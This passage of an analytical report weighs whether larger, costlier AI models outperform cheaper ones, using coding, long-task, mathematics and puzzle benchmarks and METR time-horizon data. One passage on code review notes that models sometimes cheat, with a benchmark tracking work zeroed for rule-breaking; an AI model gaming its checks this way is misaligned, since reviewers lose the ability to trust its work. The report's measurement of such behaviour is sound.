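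The choice of tasks also makes the tiers look further apart than they would in everyday coding. Terminal-Bench drops a task once every tier of every current model family solves it in all five tries. Only two tasks were dropped from version 4.0 for this reason, so the direct effect is tiny. But the benchmark's designers choose tasks that separate stronger models from weaker ones, whereas a programmer's work includes many jobs that any current model can handle.

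The coding tool a model runs in can matter as much as the model's tier. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% in OpenAI's own tool and 78.2% in the benchmark's standard one. That 5.2-point difference is larger than the gap between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. A firm using a weak coding tool might gain as much from replacing it as from paying for a more expensive model.

#### Later releases and what they cost

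By October 2026, strong models scored nearly the same on version 2.1. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 87.6%, GPT-6 Astra at 87.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol, from June, at 85.8%, all run in the same software. On version 4.0, the same three models scored 64.8%, 58.2% and 37.3%. A programmer whose work resembled the older tasks would have seen scores rise by about two points from three months of new releases.

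Snorkel AI publishes the total bill for each model's run on version 4.0. The costs per task below are that total divided by the 66 tasks, and each covers several attempts. All these models ran at maximum effort.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | 64.8% | $71 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September | 61.8% | $111 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 58.2% | $50 |
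| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 September | 58.2% | $9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | 57.9% | $94 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 22 September | 49.4% | $23 |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | 14 August | 41.8% | $41 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | 16.4% | $2 |

GPT-6.1 Sol matched Astra, OpenAI's flagship, less than four weeks after Astra's release and at under a fifth of the cost. GPT-6 Luna, in OpenAI's cheapest tier, scored about the same on these tasks as GPT-5.6 Luna had in June (17.3%), but the total cost fell from about $300 to about $100.

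A model with a lower price per token can still cost more to run. Sonnet 5.5 costs half as much per token as Opus 5.5, according to *Terminal-Bench 4.0* by AnotherWrapper, a site that compares prices and published scores. But in Snorkel AI's run, Sonnet used 19.4 billion tokens and Opus used 8 billion, so Sonnet cost more and evidently needed a great deal of inference compute. Sonnet scored three points lower in that run, which is about the margin of error, and it leads by 70.6% to 66.4% in AnotherWrapper's figures. Using more tokens doesn't always help, either. The older Sonnet 5 had the most expensive run, at $9,600, and solved only 12.4% of the tasks.

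As with the tiers on office work, none of these comparisons isolates the effect of training compute.

### Open-weight models

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 did slightly better on Terminal-Bench 4.0 than GPT-5.6 Sol had seven weeks earlier. It was still 12 points behind Claude Opus 5, the highest-scoring closed model in Snorkel AI's table released before GLM-5.3. By November 2026, an open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, led Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* with 67.2%, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 65.2% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 64.1%.

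K3.1 Pro is open, but it is too large for an ordinary desktop computer to hold. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses about 104 billion of them at a time. Its development also shows that a model can improve without a larger pretraining run. Moonshot started from the existing K3, changed part of the design to handle long inputs more efficiently, and added a large amount of reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of tasks.

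A Chinese technology news report, IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, reproduces Moonshot's own comparison with its rivals. These are four of the coding results:

| Benchmark | Kimi K3.1 Pro | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 75.5% | 77.0% | 74.2% | 74.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 65.7% | 42.3% | 66.4% | 58.2% |
| SWE Marathon | 51.7% | 40.0% | 46.3% | 42.5% |
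| Program Bench | 31.5% | 29.1% | 65.0% | 50.0% |

On DeepSWE, where all four models get their highest scores, the two open-weight models narrowly lead. On Program Bench, they score less than half as high as Opus. The kind of task seems to matter at least as much as its difficulty, since Kimi came first on SWE Marathon, where scores are nearly as low as on Program Bench. Companies choose which benchmarks to include in the comparisons they publish, so independent results deserve more weight.

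Kimi looks weaker in data from people's own work. Agent Arena, a ranking by the company Arena, is based on sessions in which people give AI agents real tasks. Arena records whether users confirm that the task is done, praise the model, complain or correct it, and how often the model's commands fail. It then estimates how much better or worse each model does than the average. Over more than 17,500 sessions, K3.1 Pro scored 5.1% above average, while K3 had scored 0.9% above. K3's commands had failed more often than most models', and the new version's failed less often. K3.1 Pro still ranked only thirteenth overall. The sessions include office work and chat as well as coding, so the ranking doesn't show which model is best at coding, but it does show that a narrow lead on Terminal-Bench doesn't guarantee satisfied users.

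### From working code to released software

A fix that passes its tests may still be unacceptable because it repeats existing code, changes unrelated files, or is too convoluted to alter safely later. Cognition, a coding-tool company, built the *FrontierCode* benchmark to measure this. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 maintainers, the people who look after open-source projects, wrote tasks based on their own code and spent over 40 hours on each. The benchmark mainly assesses whether a maintainer would merge the model's change, meaning accept it into the project. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that graders combine hidden tests with the maintainer's own list of requirements on matters such as style and the project's conventions.

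Results on other new benchmarks suggest that models still have plenty of room to improve by stricter standards. On Senior SWE-bench, which uses senior-level engineering tasks, Snorkel AI lists a best "tasteful solve rate" of 39.3% for Opus 5.5, followed by Astra at 36.8% and Fable 5.1 at 34.7%. On SWE-bench CLI, which requires changes across several files, the best score is 16.6%. The leading models are only a few points apart on both benchmarks. Given the trouble with SWE-bench, however, some failures may be due to the benchmarks rather than the models.

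After code is written, somebody must check it, merge it with other people's changes and release it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI led to far more coding activity but only 30% more software releases. If the later stages take as long as before, there is a limit to how much faster coding can increase the number of releases.

Suppose a small feature takes ten hours: four to write the code, three to review it, and three to agree on what to build and integrate the result. A model that makes the writing three times as fast cuts the total to 7.3 hours, so the team can release 36% more features in the same time. A model that wrote the code instantly would raise that gain to 67%. But if the first model also wrote code clean enough to halve the review time, the total would fall to 5.8 hours and the gain would be 71%. A larger model would therefore help this team more by halving review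 time than by eliminating the remaining coding time.

Larger models may do that by making fewer mistakes, so that a change goes back for correction once instead of three times. Better scores on FrontierCode would be more convincing evidence of this than better scores on SWE-bench. But a reviewer still has to read the code and understand it well enough to take responsibility for it. Models also sometimes cheat, and Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* tracks how often work that would have passed scores zero because the model broke the rules. A reviewer who has seen this will probably want to look closely at work from any model, however large.

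More output can make review harder. If a team can review 20 changes a week and its agents start producing 40, the backlog will grow by 20 each week. A model could do the first review, and a larger one might catch more faults. But it couldn't remove delays that depend on how the firm works, such as waiting for someone to decide whether customers need a feature or for another department to approve a new database.

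Extra ability can also lead a model to do unnecessary work. Simon Willison, a programmer, asked Fable to fix a simple visual bug in an app. *When will language models be good enough?* (Raffel, 2026) reports that the model spent a lot of time and computation building its own system for running the app and taking screenshots, then changed two lines. Raffel suspects that a weaker model with a ready-made screenshot tool would have done the job better. Nobody ran that comparison, and one bug can't show how often a larger model wastes effort. But a team that fixes such bugs every day could easily test the idea by giving a cheaper model the tool and counting how many of its fixes reviewers accept.

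## Do larger models gain more on long tasks?

The stronger tiers' lead on Terminal-Bench was larger on longer tasks, but the longer tasks were also harder and more specialised. To see whether length alone favours larger models, researchers need a task that gets longer without getting harder.

### Long chains of easy steps

Sinha and colleagues built such a task from simple addition. The model receives a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model is given one word and must look up its number, add it to a running total and report the result. The prompt supplies the numbers and the order of the steps, so the model needs no outside knowledge or plan and only has to repeat an easy step correctly.

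The researchers tested Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Google's Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion, and told them to answer without reasoning first. All but the two 4-billion-parameter models got the first turn right almost every time, so a one-turn test would have given no reason to use anything bigger than Qwen3-8B. Over more turns, the larger models kept the total correct for much longer. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having the correct total.

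That is surprisingly poor for models that hardly ever fail the first turn. With a constant 99% chance of getting each turn right, a model's chance of completing every turn without an error would fall to 50% only after 69 turns. These models fell below 50% within 15 turns, so their average accuracy per turn must have been under about 95.5%. They were therefore getting worse as the task went on.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the record of a model's earlier answers with one they had written themselves. When every earlier answer in the record was correct, larger models were more accurate at turn 100 than smaller ones, and three models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect, so size helps a model cope with a long record. But when the record was full of mistakes, even the largest models made more mistakes themselves. The researchers attribute this to pretraining,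 which teaches a model to continue text in the most likely way, and the likely continuation of a list of wrong totals is another wrong total.

The reasoning versions of Qwen3 didn't have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 was about the same whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. Deleting the old answers from the record helped models that didn't reason, but telling those models to check their own work didn't fully solve the problem. Developers can delete the old answers in the software around a model, without further training.

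In another version of the task, the model received many words at once and had to give their sum in a single answer. The researchers measured how many words each model could add with at least 80% accuracy. Without reasoning, neither DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, nor Kimi K2, with about a trillion, could add more than six. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version of V3, could add over 100. For the other reasoning models, the limit was 2,176 words for GPT-5, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Grok 4 had the largest known training run of its time, yet it could add less than a fifth as many words as GPT-5.

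These experiments are good evidence that a model's size can matter on a long task even when it seems not to matter on a short one, but much weaker evidence about the rate of return. Sinha and colleagues chose not to fit a scaling law because they had at most four sizes in a family, and they compared models by parameter count rather than training compute. If all the Qwen3 models were trained on the same amount of text, the largest took about eight times as much compute as the smallest.

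The task is also artificial. A model that can run code could write a three-line program to add the numbers, and its size would hardly matter. Real work involves many possible actions at each step, and mistakes are often easy to undo, but the main measure here counts any mistake as a failure. However, Sinha and colleagues also found that errors lead to further errors on three more realistic tests, in which models shop online, search for information or act in a simulated household. They describe success on the running sum as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

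### How METR measures a time horizon

METR uses more realistic tasks and measures their length by how long they take people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, timed on human experts, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that the original tasks covered software and research and took people from one second to 16 hours.

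Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* sets out the method. Each model attempts each task about eight times. METR then fits a curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time, which can be written as

log-odds of success = b·(log₁₀(H) − log₁₀(T))

where T is the time a person needs, H is the model's 50% horizon and b is the steepness of the curve. When T equals H, the log-odds are zero and the chance of success is one half. The hours belong to the person, not the model, which may finish much sooner. A 12-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a firm can hand over a day's work and walk away, because half the attempts at tasks of that length would fail.

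The horizons have grown from seconds to hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In May 2026, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

METR considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable when measured with the tasks it was then using. To estimate a model's horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes and others that it usually fails. Once a model solves most of the longest tasks, there are so few failures that a horizon of 20 hours and one of 60 may fit the results almost equally well. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was below 16 hours, but its margin of error still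 ran from 5 to 66 hours.

METR has since added much longer tasks. The full title of its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report, notes that some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

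Doubling the time horizon takes more progress at some task lengths than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. For models, 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult than two-minute tasks, but above 30 minutes difficulty rose almost steadily. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Most of the apparent leap from GPT-4 to o1 falls in the easier range.

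### How much of the growth comes from larger runs?

If task length doubles with every 90-fold increase in compute, as assumed earlier, it grows in proportion to C^0.154, where C is compute. When compute grows fivefold a year, task length then grows about 1.3-fold a year. The corrected Chinchilla exponents give almost the same result. METR's original trend was a doubling every seven months, or 3.3-fold growth a year. Its more recent data suggested a doubling every four months, or eightfold growth a year.

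If the formula is right, the gap is too big for better methods to fill. For horizons to grow 3.3-fold a year, effective compute would have to grow more than 2,000-fold a year. Training compute grows fivefold, so better methods and data would have to contribute a factor of about 450. Even with the corrected exponents, they would have to contribute more than 150, and the highest estimate of their progress is 60-fold. So some part of the chain from loss to step accuracy to hours of work must be wrong.

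In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) compared time horizons directly with training compute. They used two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, whose members differ mainly in size and training compute. Within a family, the horizon grew roughly as C^0.454, where C is training compute. A tenfold larger run therefore lengthened the horizon about 2.8-fold, and a fivefold larger run about 2.1-fold. These gains are far larger than the simple formula predicts.

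The table shows what share of METR's trend each estimate would explain if compute for frontier models grew fivefold a year. Each share is a ratio of the logarithms of the growth rates.

| Source of the estimate | Horizon growth from larger runs | Share of a seven-month doubling | Share of a four-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple formula | 1.3-fold a year | 21% | 12% |
| Llama and Qwen families | 2.1-fold a year | 61% | 35% |

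The evidence for the higher estimate is limited. The researchers inferred most of the horizons from scores on other benchmarks. They ran the Llama models on METR's own tasks, but less carefully than METR normally does. The line also flattened for the largest models, perhaps partly because Meta trained every Llama size on the same text, so the balance between parameters and text changes from one size to the next. The 0.454 slope already corrects for this, but some flattening remained. Both families also answer without long reasoning, so a larger run might lengthen the horizon of a current reasoning model by more or by less.

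Training compute didn't grow fivefold a year for every model, either. By Epoch AI's estimate, o3 used less than three times as much training compute as GPT-4. At the Llama and Qwen slope, tripling compute lengthens the horizon about 1.65-fold. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's original paper, puts o3's horizon at roughly 110 minutes, about 27 times GPT-4's four minutes. A larger final run therefore explains at most about 15% of the logarithmic increase, even on the more generous estimate.

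METR attributes most of the growth in horizons to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. This fits Sinha and colleagues' finding that reasoning stops one error from leading to the next. An agent that runs its program, reads the error message and fixes the fault can recover from many mistakes that would make a running sum wrong. The simple formula leaves out all of these gains.

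Whitfill and colleagues estimate that better methods multiplied effective compute by about 3.5 each year, with a 95% range from about 2 to 37. They took the growth in horizons, subtracted what larger runs would explain, and attributed the remainder to methods. The 3.5 therefore includes any benefit from longer reasoning or better tools, and it is not independent evidence that methods account for the rest of the growth.

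They also argue that better methods depend on compute, because researchers need it for experiments. In their model, horizon growth is proportional to growth in total research and development compute, so halving compute growth halves horizon growth. They applied this to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows after about 2028, and got a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029.

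The model assumes that compute, not researchers' time, limits progress in methods, and that AI doesn't remove this limit by doing the research itself. Adding human researchers to the model made little difference, as halving compute growth still slowed horizon growth by about 45%, compared with 50% without them. If the model is right, compute matters a great deal for long tasks, but a company may get more from using it for experiments than for a bigger final training run.

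### Why do the worker ratings point the other way?

In the survey by Mertens and colleagues, larger models led by about nine percentage points on ten-minute tasks but by only about four on tasks that take a person a week. That seems to contradict both the running sum and METR's trend.

A longer horizon, however, doesn't mean a larger model's advantage keeps growing as tasks get longer. Suppose one model has a horizon of an hour, and another from the same family, trained with ten times the compute, has a horizon of 2.8 hours. The steepness of the curve below is the same for both models and comes from the fivefold ratio between METR's 50% and 80% horizons.

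| Time a person needs | Smaller model | Larger model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 88% | 95% | 7 points |
| 1 hour | 50% | 71% | 21 points |
| 10 hours | 12% | 25% | 13 points |
| 100 hours | 1.9% | 4.5% | 2.6 points |

The larger model gains most on tasks close to the limit of what the smaller one can do. On much shorter tasks both usually succeed, and on much longer ones both usually fail. In each row, the larger model's odds of success are about 2.5 times the smaller one's. If a task were a chain of independent steps, this ratio would grow with the number of steps. A model with 99% accuracy per step would have about twice the odds of success of one with 98% on a single step, and nearly four times the odds on a hundred steps.

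In the survey, the lead of large models over small ones shrank on longer tasks whether measured in percentage points or in odds. Large models had about 1.5 times the odds of success of small ones on ten-minute tasks and about 1.2 times on week-long ones. A lead in percentage points can shrink simply because both models are failing, as in the table, but that does not explain the survey's result. Its success rates ran from about 45% to 69%, near the middle of the curve, where a given difference in odds produces the largest difference in points.

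Exactness could matter more, because one wrong number spoils a running sum, while a manager may accept a report with a clumsy paragraph. If exactness were the whole explanation, stricter standards should bring the survey results closer to those for the running sum, but the large models' lead shrank at nearly the same rate when raters required average or superior work. That doesn't settle the question, because even the top rating is a judgement of overall quality, and a rater may give a 9 to a persuasive budget memo without checking every figure.

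The labels "large" and "small" are also only a rough guide to training compute. Mertens and colleagues classify models by total parameters, including those a model leaves idle on most tokens. They therefore count OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as large and Llama 3.1 70B as small, although Llama uses all 70 billion of its parameters for each token and gpt-oss-120b uses only 5.1 billion, so Llama took almost 14 times as much compute per token of training text. Mislabeling models in this way could make the large models' lead look too small at every task length, but it doesn't readily explain why the lead shrinks as tasks get longer. Sinha and colleagues also compared models by parameter count, and they found that the lead grew with task length.

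The most convincing difference between METR's tasks and those in the survey by Mertens and colleagues is what makes them long. Mertens and colleagues refitted METR's data and found that a tenfold increase in task length lowered the log-odds of success by 1.08, compared with 0.27 in their survey. A 60% success rate would therefore fall to 34% on METR's tasks and to 53% on the survey's. They ruled out several more mundane explanations. Removing METR's shortest tasks barely changed its curve, and errors in the workers' time estimates could account for the difference only if a typical estimate was wrong by a factor of 5.5.

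Subject matter doesn't explain the difference either. METR's tasks are mostly software, but the survey's curve for computer and mathematical jobs was almost as flat as its average, with a drop of 0.29. This suggests that the form of the task matters more than its subject. In the survey, a model reads a short description and writes one reply. On METR's tasks, it must run commands and use the results to decide what to do next, so an early mistake can spoil later work. Making a task ten times longer for humans probably adds many more dependent steps to METR's tasks than to the survey's. However, raters judged the survey answers while automatic checks scored METR's, and the available data can't fully separate the effect of scoring from the effect of task form.

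This would explain why the large models' lead doesn't grow with task length in the survey, but not why it shrinks. Mertens and colleagues give a mathematical account in which a model fails when a task has more dependent steps than it can sustain. In that account, a model that sustains longer chains gains the same amount in log-odds at every length. Newer models followed this pattern, but larger ones didn't.

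Larger models may lack training in combining skills, as Mertens and colleagues suggest. It may also be hard to describe a week of work well in 150 words. If the description doesn't make clear what a good result would look like, a rater may reject an answer for reasons no model could have foreseen, and a larger model would have little chance to show its advantage.

How long a task takes a person is therefore a poor guide to whether a larger model is worth using. Making fewer mistakes may help greatly with a week-long reconciliation in which each entry depends on the last, but it may not help much with a strategy paper that takes a consultant a week if the model writes it in one go from a short brief.

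### Long runs and whole projects

Longer tasks also give a model more time to improve its own work, and some models use that time much better than others. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 71 tasks from AutoLab and EdgeBench, two benchmarks of sustained research and engineering. The tasks include speeding up computer systems, developing machine-learning models and proving mathematical statements. The researchers recorded the best verified result at several points in each run. Runs on EdgeBench lasted up to 12 hours.

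Average scores rose from 38.3 early in a run to 44.9 at the end, while the share of models still improving on a given task fell from 83% to 48%. The average kept rising because a shrinking group of models continued to improve, while the others had stalled.

Early scores were a poor guide to which models would keep improving. On formal mathematics, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 started at about the same level and then diverged. On system optimisation, three models made at least 91% of their gains in the first 60% of the time, whereas the open-weight GLM 5.2 made only 71.5%. A half-hour trial could therefore lead a firm to choose the wrong model for an overnight job.

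Zheng and colleagues fitted a formula in which each doubling of running time multiplies the odds corresponding to a model's score by a constant factor, which depends on the model and the kind of task. They then used the formula's predictions to stop runs that seemed unlikely to improve. On past data, this saved about a third of the running time and lowered the score by 2.4% on AutoLab and 3.3% on EdgeBench. The ten models differ in methods and data as well as size, so the results show the gain from more inference compute, not from a larger training run. They also show that starting well and continuing to improve are different abilities, so a comparison of larger and smaller models should follow both through the whole run.

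Developers can also train for long tasks directly. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) describes Agents-A1, a 35-billion-parameter model trained on long records of agents' actions, results and checks, which average 45,000 tokens. The paper's subtitle claims performance on a par with trillion-parameter models. That claim needs independent tests, because developers often choose comparisons that favour their own models. Some of the training data may also have come from larger models. METR had suggested earlier, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), that post-training might lengthen horizons more efficiently than pretraining, but it warned that the early gains could be a one-time boost from easy improvements.

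On AA-Briefcase's weeks-long office projects, the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5.5 slightly outscored Opus 5.5, though we can't tell from a model's price how much compute was used to train it.

Benchmarks of long tasks leave out much of what makes a real project long. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's horizon provides almost no evidence about whether AI can replace knowledge workers. He draws partly on METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones. A computer can score every METR task, none involves working with other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few punish a single mistake severely. Someone moving a firm's payroll to a new system faces all the difficulties that these tasks lack or rarely include, and may also have to ask several departments what the system should do.

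METR's November update to its tests tried to include tasks that require more judgement, according to Newsroom America. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Reinforcement learning has improved models' coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers, but it is harder to apply when nobody can quickly tell whether a result is good. A larger training run doesn't remove that difficulty by itself, though neither test compared models that differed only in size.

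Data from inside AI companies also suggest that benchmark horizons overstate progress on everyday work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's trend with figures OpenAI and Google have released about their own use of AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's models could handle with 80% success grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Naam attributes the gap to the messiness of real work and to benchmarks that favour tasks a machine can mark as right or wrong. The comparison covers only a few months and mixes different kinds of work, so it can't show that larger runs have stopped lengthening the tasks models can finish. But it gives firms a good reason to measure how long a task AI can complete on their own projects. An agent that finishes a well-specified eight-hour task may still need a developer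 to step in after 40 minutes when the customer hasn't decided what the software should do.

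## On which hard problems do the largest models pull ahead?

If larger training runs mainly add rare skills, the most expensive models should lead most clearly on hard problems, such as proving an unproven lemma. The closest available test compares models that one company releases on the same day at different prices.

### Three tiers released together

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) allows such a comparison. On 9 July 2026 the company released Sol at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, Terra at half Sol's price, and Luna at a fifth of Sol's price.

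The table lists eight tests from easiest to hardest, ranked by Sol's score. GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, and FrontierMath has original mathematics problems. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in turning a software flaw into a working attack. Agents' Last Exam covers long professional workflows in 55 fields, GeneBench Pro covers long analyses in genomics, and ARC-AGI-3 contains unfamiliar puzzle games. The last column shows Sol's odds of success divided by Luna's.

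| Test | Sol ($5/$30) | Terra ($2.50/$15) | Luna ($1/$6) | Sol's odds relative to Luna's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 94.6% | 92.9% | 92.3% | 1.5 |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | 89.0% | 84.9% | 78.6% | 2.2 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83.0% | 68.3% | 58.5% | 3.5 |
| ExploitBench | 73.5% | 52.9% | 33.2% | 5.6 |
| Agents' Last Exam | 52.7% | 50.4% | 50.3% | 1.1 |
| GeneBench Pro | 28.7% | 23.3% | 10.8% | 3.3 |
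| AutomationBench | 18.1% | 15.2% | 14.9% | 1.3 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 7.8% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 47 |

These are probably each model's best scores at any effort setting. OpenAI reported scores this way in its September results, which repeat several of Sol's scores. The tiers may therefore have used different amounts of inference compute.

Within mathematics, Sol's lead grows with difficulty, whether measured in points or in odds, but this pattern doesn't hold across subjects. All three models failed more than four-fifths of AutomationBench's business workflows, yet Sol barely beat Luna. They failed about half of Agents' Last Exam, with almost equal scores. A model can score low because a test needs a rare insight, or because the model clicked the wrong button or misread what the client wanted. A more expensive tier seems to help much less with wrong clicks and misreadings.

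Sol even scored lower than Terra on two of OpenAI's tests of AI research. Terra scored 14.5% on NanoGPT to Sol's 9.7%, and led by about a point on PostTrainBench Lite, though that smaller gap could easily be noise.

### Mathematics

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes the harder set as 43 exceptionally difficult problems. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. The model can run code while it works. A program checks its final answer, and the model doesn't have to supply a proof.

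Two of the 43 problems are public, which leaves 41 for scoring. The July results correspond to 34 correct answers for Sol, 28 for Terra and 24 for Luna. Sol's ten-problem lead over Luna is probably too large to be luck, but its six-problem lead over Terra might be luck.

In September, GPT-6 Astra, priced at $10 and $50, solved 40 of the 41 problems. Claude Fable 5.1 solved 36, and Claude Opus 5, from Anthropic's tier below Fable, solved 30. Comparisons between the companies need some caution because OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it.

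Astra's lead over cheaper models didn't last. LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4* ranks GPT-6.1 Sol first, with 100% in a maximum-effort run by Epoch AI dated 29 September. GPT-6.1 Sol costs a fifth as much per token as Astra did.

#### Problems that nobody had solved

Tier 4 problems have known answers. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a harder test made of open questions from the mathematician Paul Erdős, who posed many hundreds of them. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues these problems, picked 68 that he considered significant and difficult, all unsolved in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

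Each model gets one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. A fixed dollar budget puts expensive models at a disadvantage. Spent entirely on output, $300 buys 6 million tokens from Astra and 10 million from GPT-5.6 Sol.

Astra nevertheless solved two problems, at $218 and $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 solved none. That difference alone is weak evidence, since a model with Astra's 3% success rate would score zero about one time in eight. But when Epoch AI ran Astra repeatedly, it solved those two problems in all ten attempts, never spending more than $271. The other four models had only one try at each. Astra was clearly better on these two problems, but two problems are little evidence of how far ahead it was on difficult mathematics in general.

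Astra used more inference compute, through larger budgets and more attempts, to solve three further problems that it had missed in a single $300 attempt. The solutions cost between $363 and $1,384 each, but most attempts failed. The total cost was more than $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved, compared with $10,000 in the original run.

The Lean requirement may make weaker models look worse at finding ideas than they are, because a model could have the right idea but run out of money while formalising it. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, its written proof was 18 pages long, while the later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines.

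Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) counts 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's October release of more than 700 proofs. The count includes solutions by anyone, with any budget, so it doesn't help compare tiers.

Some users report a similar lead on their own problems. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, by thezvi, collects reactions to GPT-6.2 Astra. One person had worked on a mathematics project with Claude Opus 5.5 for two months before Astra finished it. Another tries the cheaper Sol first and turns to Astra only when Sol fails, and he now uses Sol more. Most of the reactions were negative, often because Astra misjudged what people wanted. These are anecdotes from people who chose to post, but they fit the difference between mathematics and office workflows in the July scores.

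### Unfamiliar puzzles

ARC-AGI-3 gives a model small games without explaining the rules. The model has to work out what each action does and reach the goal in few moves. Because the games are new to it, remembering facts should help less than on an exam.

The software around the model greatly affects the result. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports scores under two conditions. In its Standard harness, every model has the same minimal interface and can carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by the model's developer, such as preserving the model's reasoning between moves and compressing long conversations. The table combines ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* with the November results that thezvi quotes. The costs are for a complete run.

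| Model | Price per million tokens | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10/$50 | 62.7%, $26,000 | 99.9%, $19,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8/$40 | 70.3%, $24,200 | 100%, $4,100 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2/$10 | 54.9%, $5,500 | 98.2%, $1,500 |

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on the same day. In the Standard harness, Astra led Sol by 15 points. With the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort led Sol at high effort by less than two points. Anyone able to use the Provider Adapter could therefore get almost all of Astra's performance from Sol, the cheaper model.

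Comparing scores from different harnesses exaggerates progress. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that in the widely repeated jump from GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% to GPT-6 Astra's 99.9%, only Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter. On the Standard harness, the score still rose enormously, from 7.8% to 62.7%. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to none.

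The same problem affects the July tiers. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the official software discarded Sol's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping that reasoning and compressing older context raised the score. ARC Prize replied that it uses one standard approach for official results to keep comparisons fair. Sol's odds were 47 times Luna's in July, but the ratio might have been far smaller if both models had kept their reasoning.

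GPT-6.2 Astra's lead over Sol, measured in points, grew with the difficulty of the puzzles. It was one point on ARC-AGI-1, ten on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 on the Standard harness of the newer ARC-AGI-3. Measured in odds, however, the lead was largest on ARC-AGI-2, at 3.8 to one, compared with about two to one on ARC-AGI-3.

Much cheaper models remain far behind. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Claude Haiku 5.5 at 89.0%, 61.3% and 2.8% on the three sets, and Gemini 4 Argon, from the following week, at 98.5%, 91.3% and 97.5%. Argon launched at 20 times Haiku's price for short prompts. The two models come from different companies and the list includes Provider Adapter results, so software may explain much of the last gap. The 30-point gap on ARC-AGI-2 doesn't have that problem, and it suggests that small models still struggle with new puzzles even though the leading tiers now score nearly the same.

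### Expert questions

Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of difficult questions that specialists wrote across many academic fields. OpenAI's September results give scores with tools allowed, again at each model's best effort setting:

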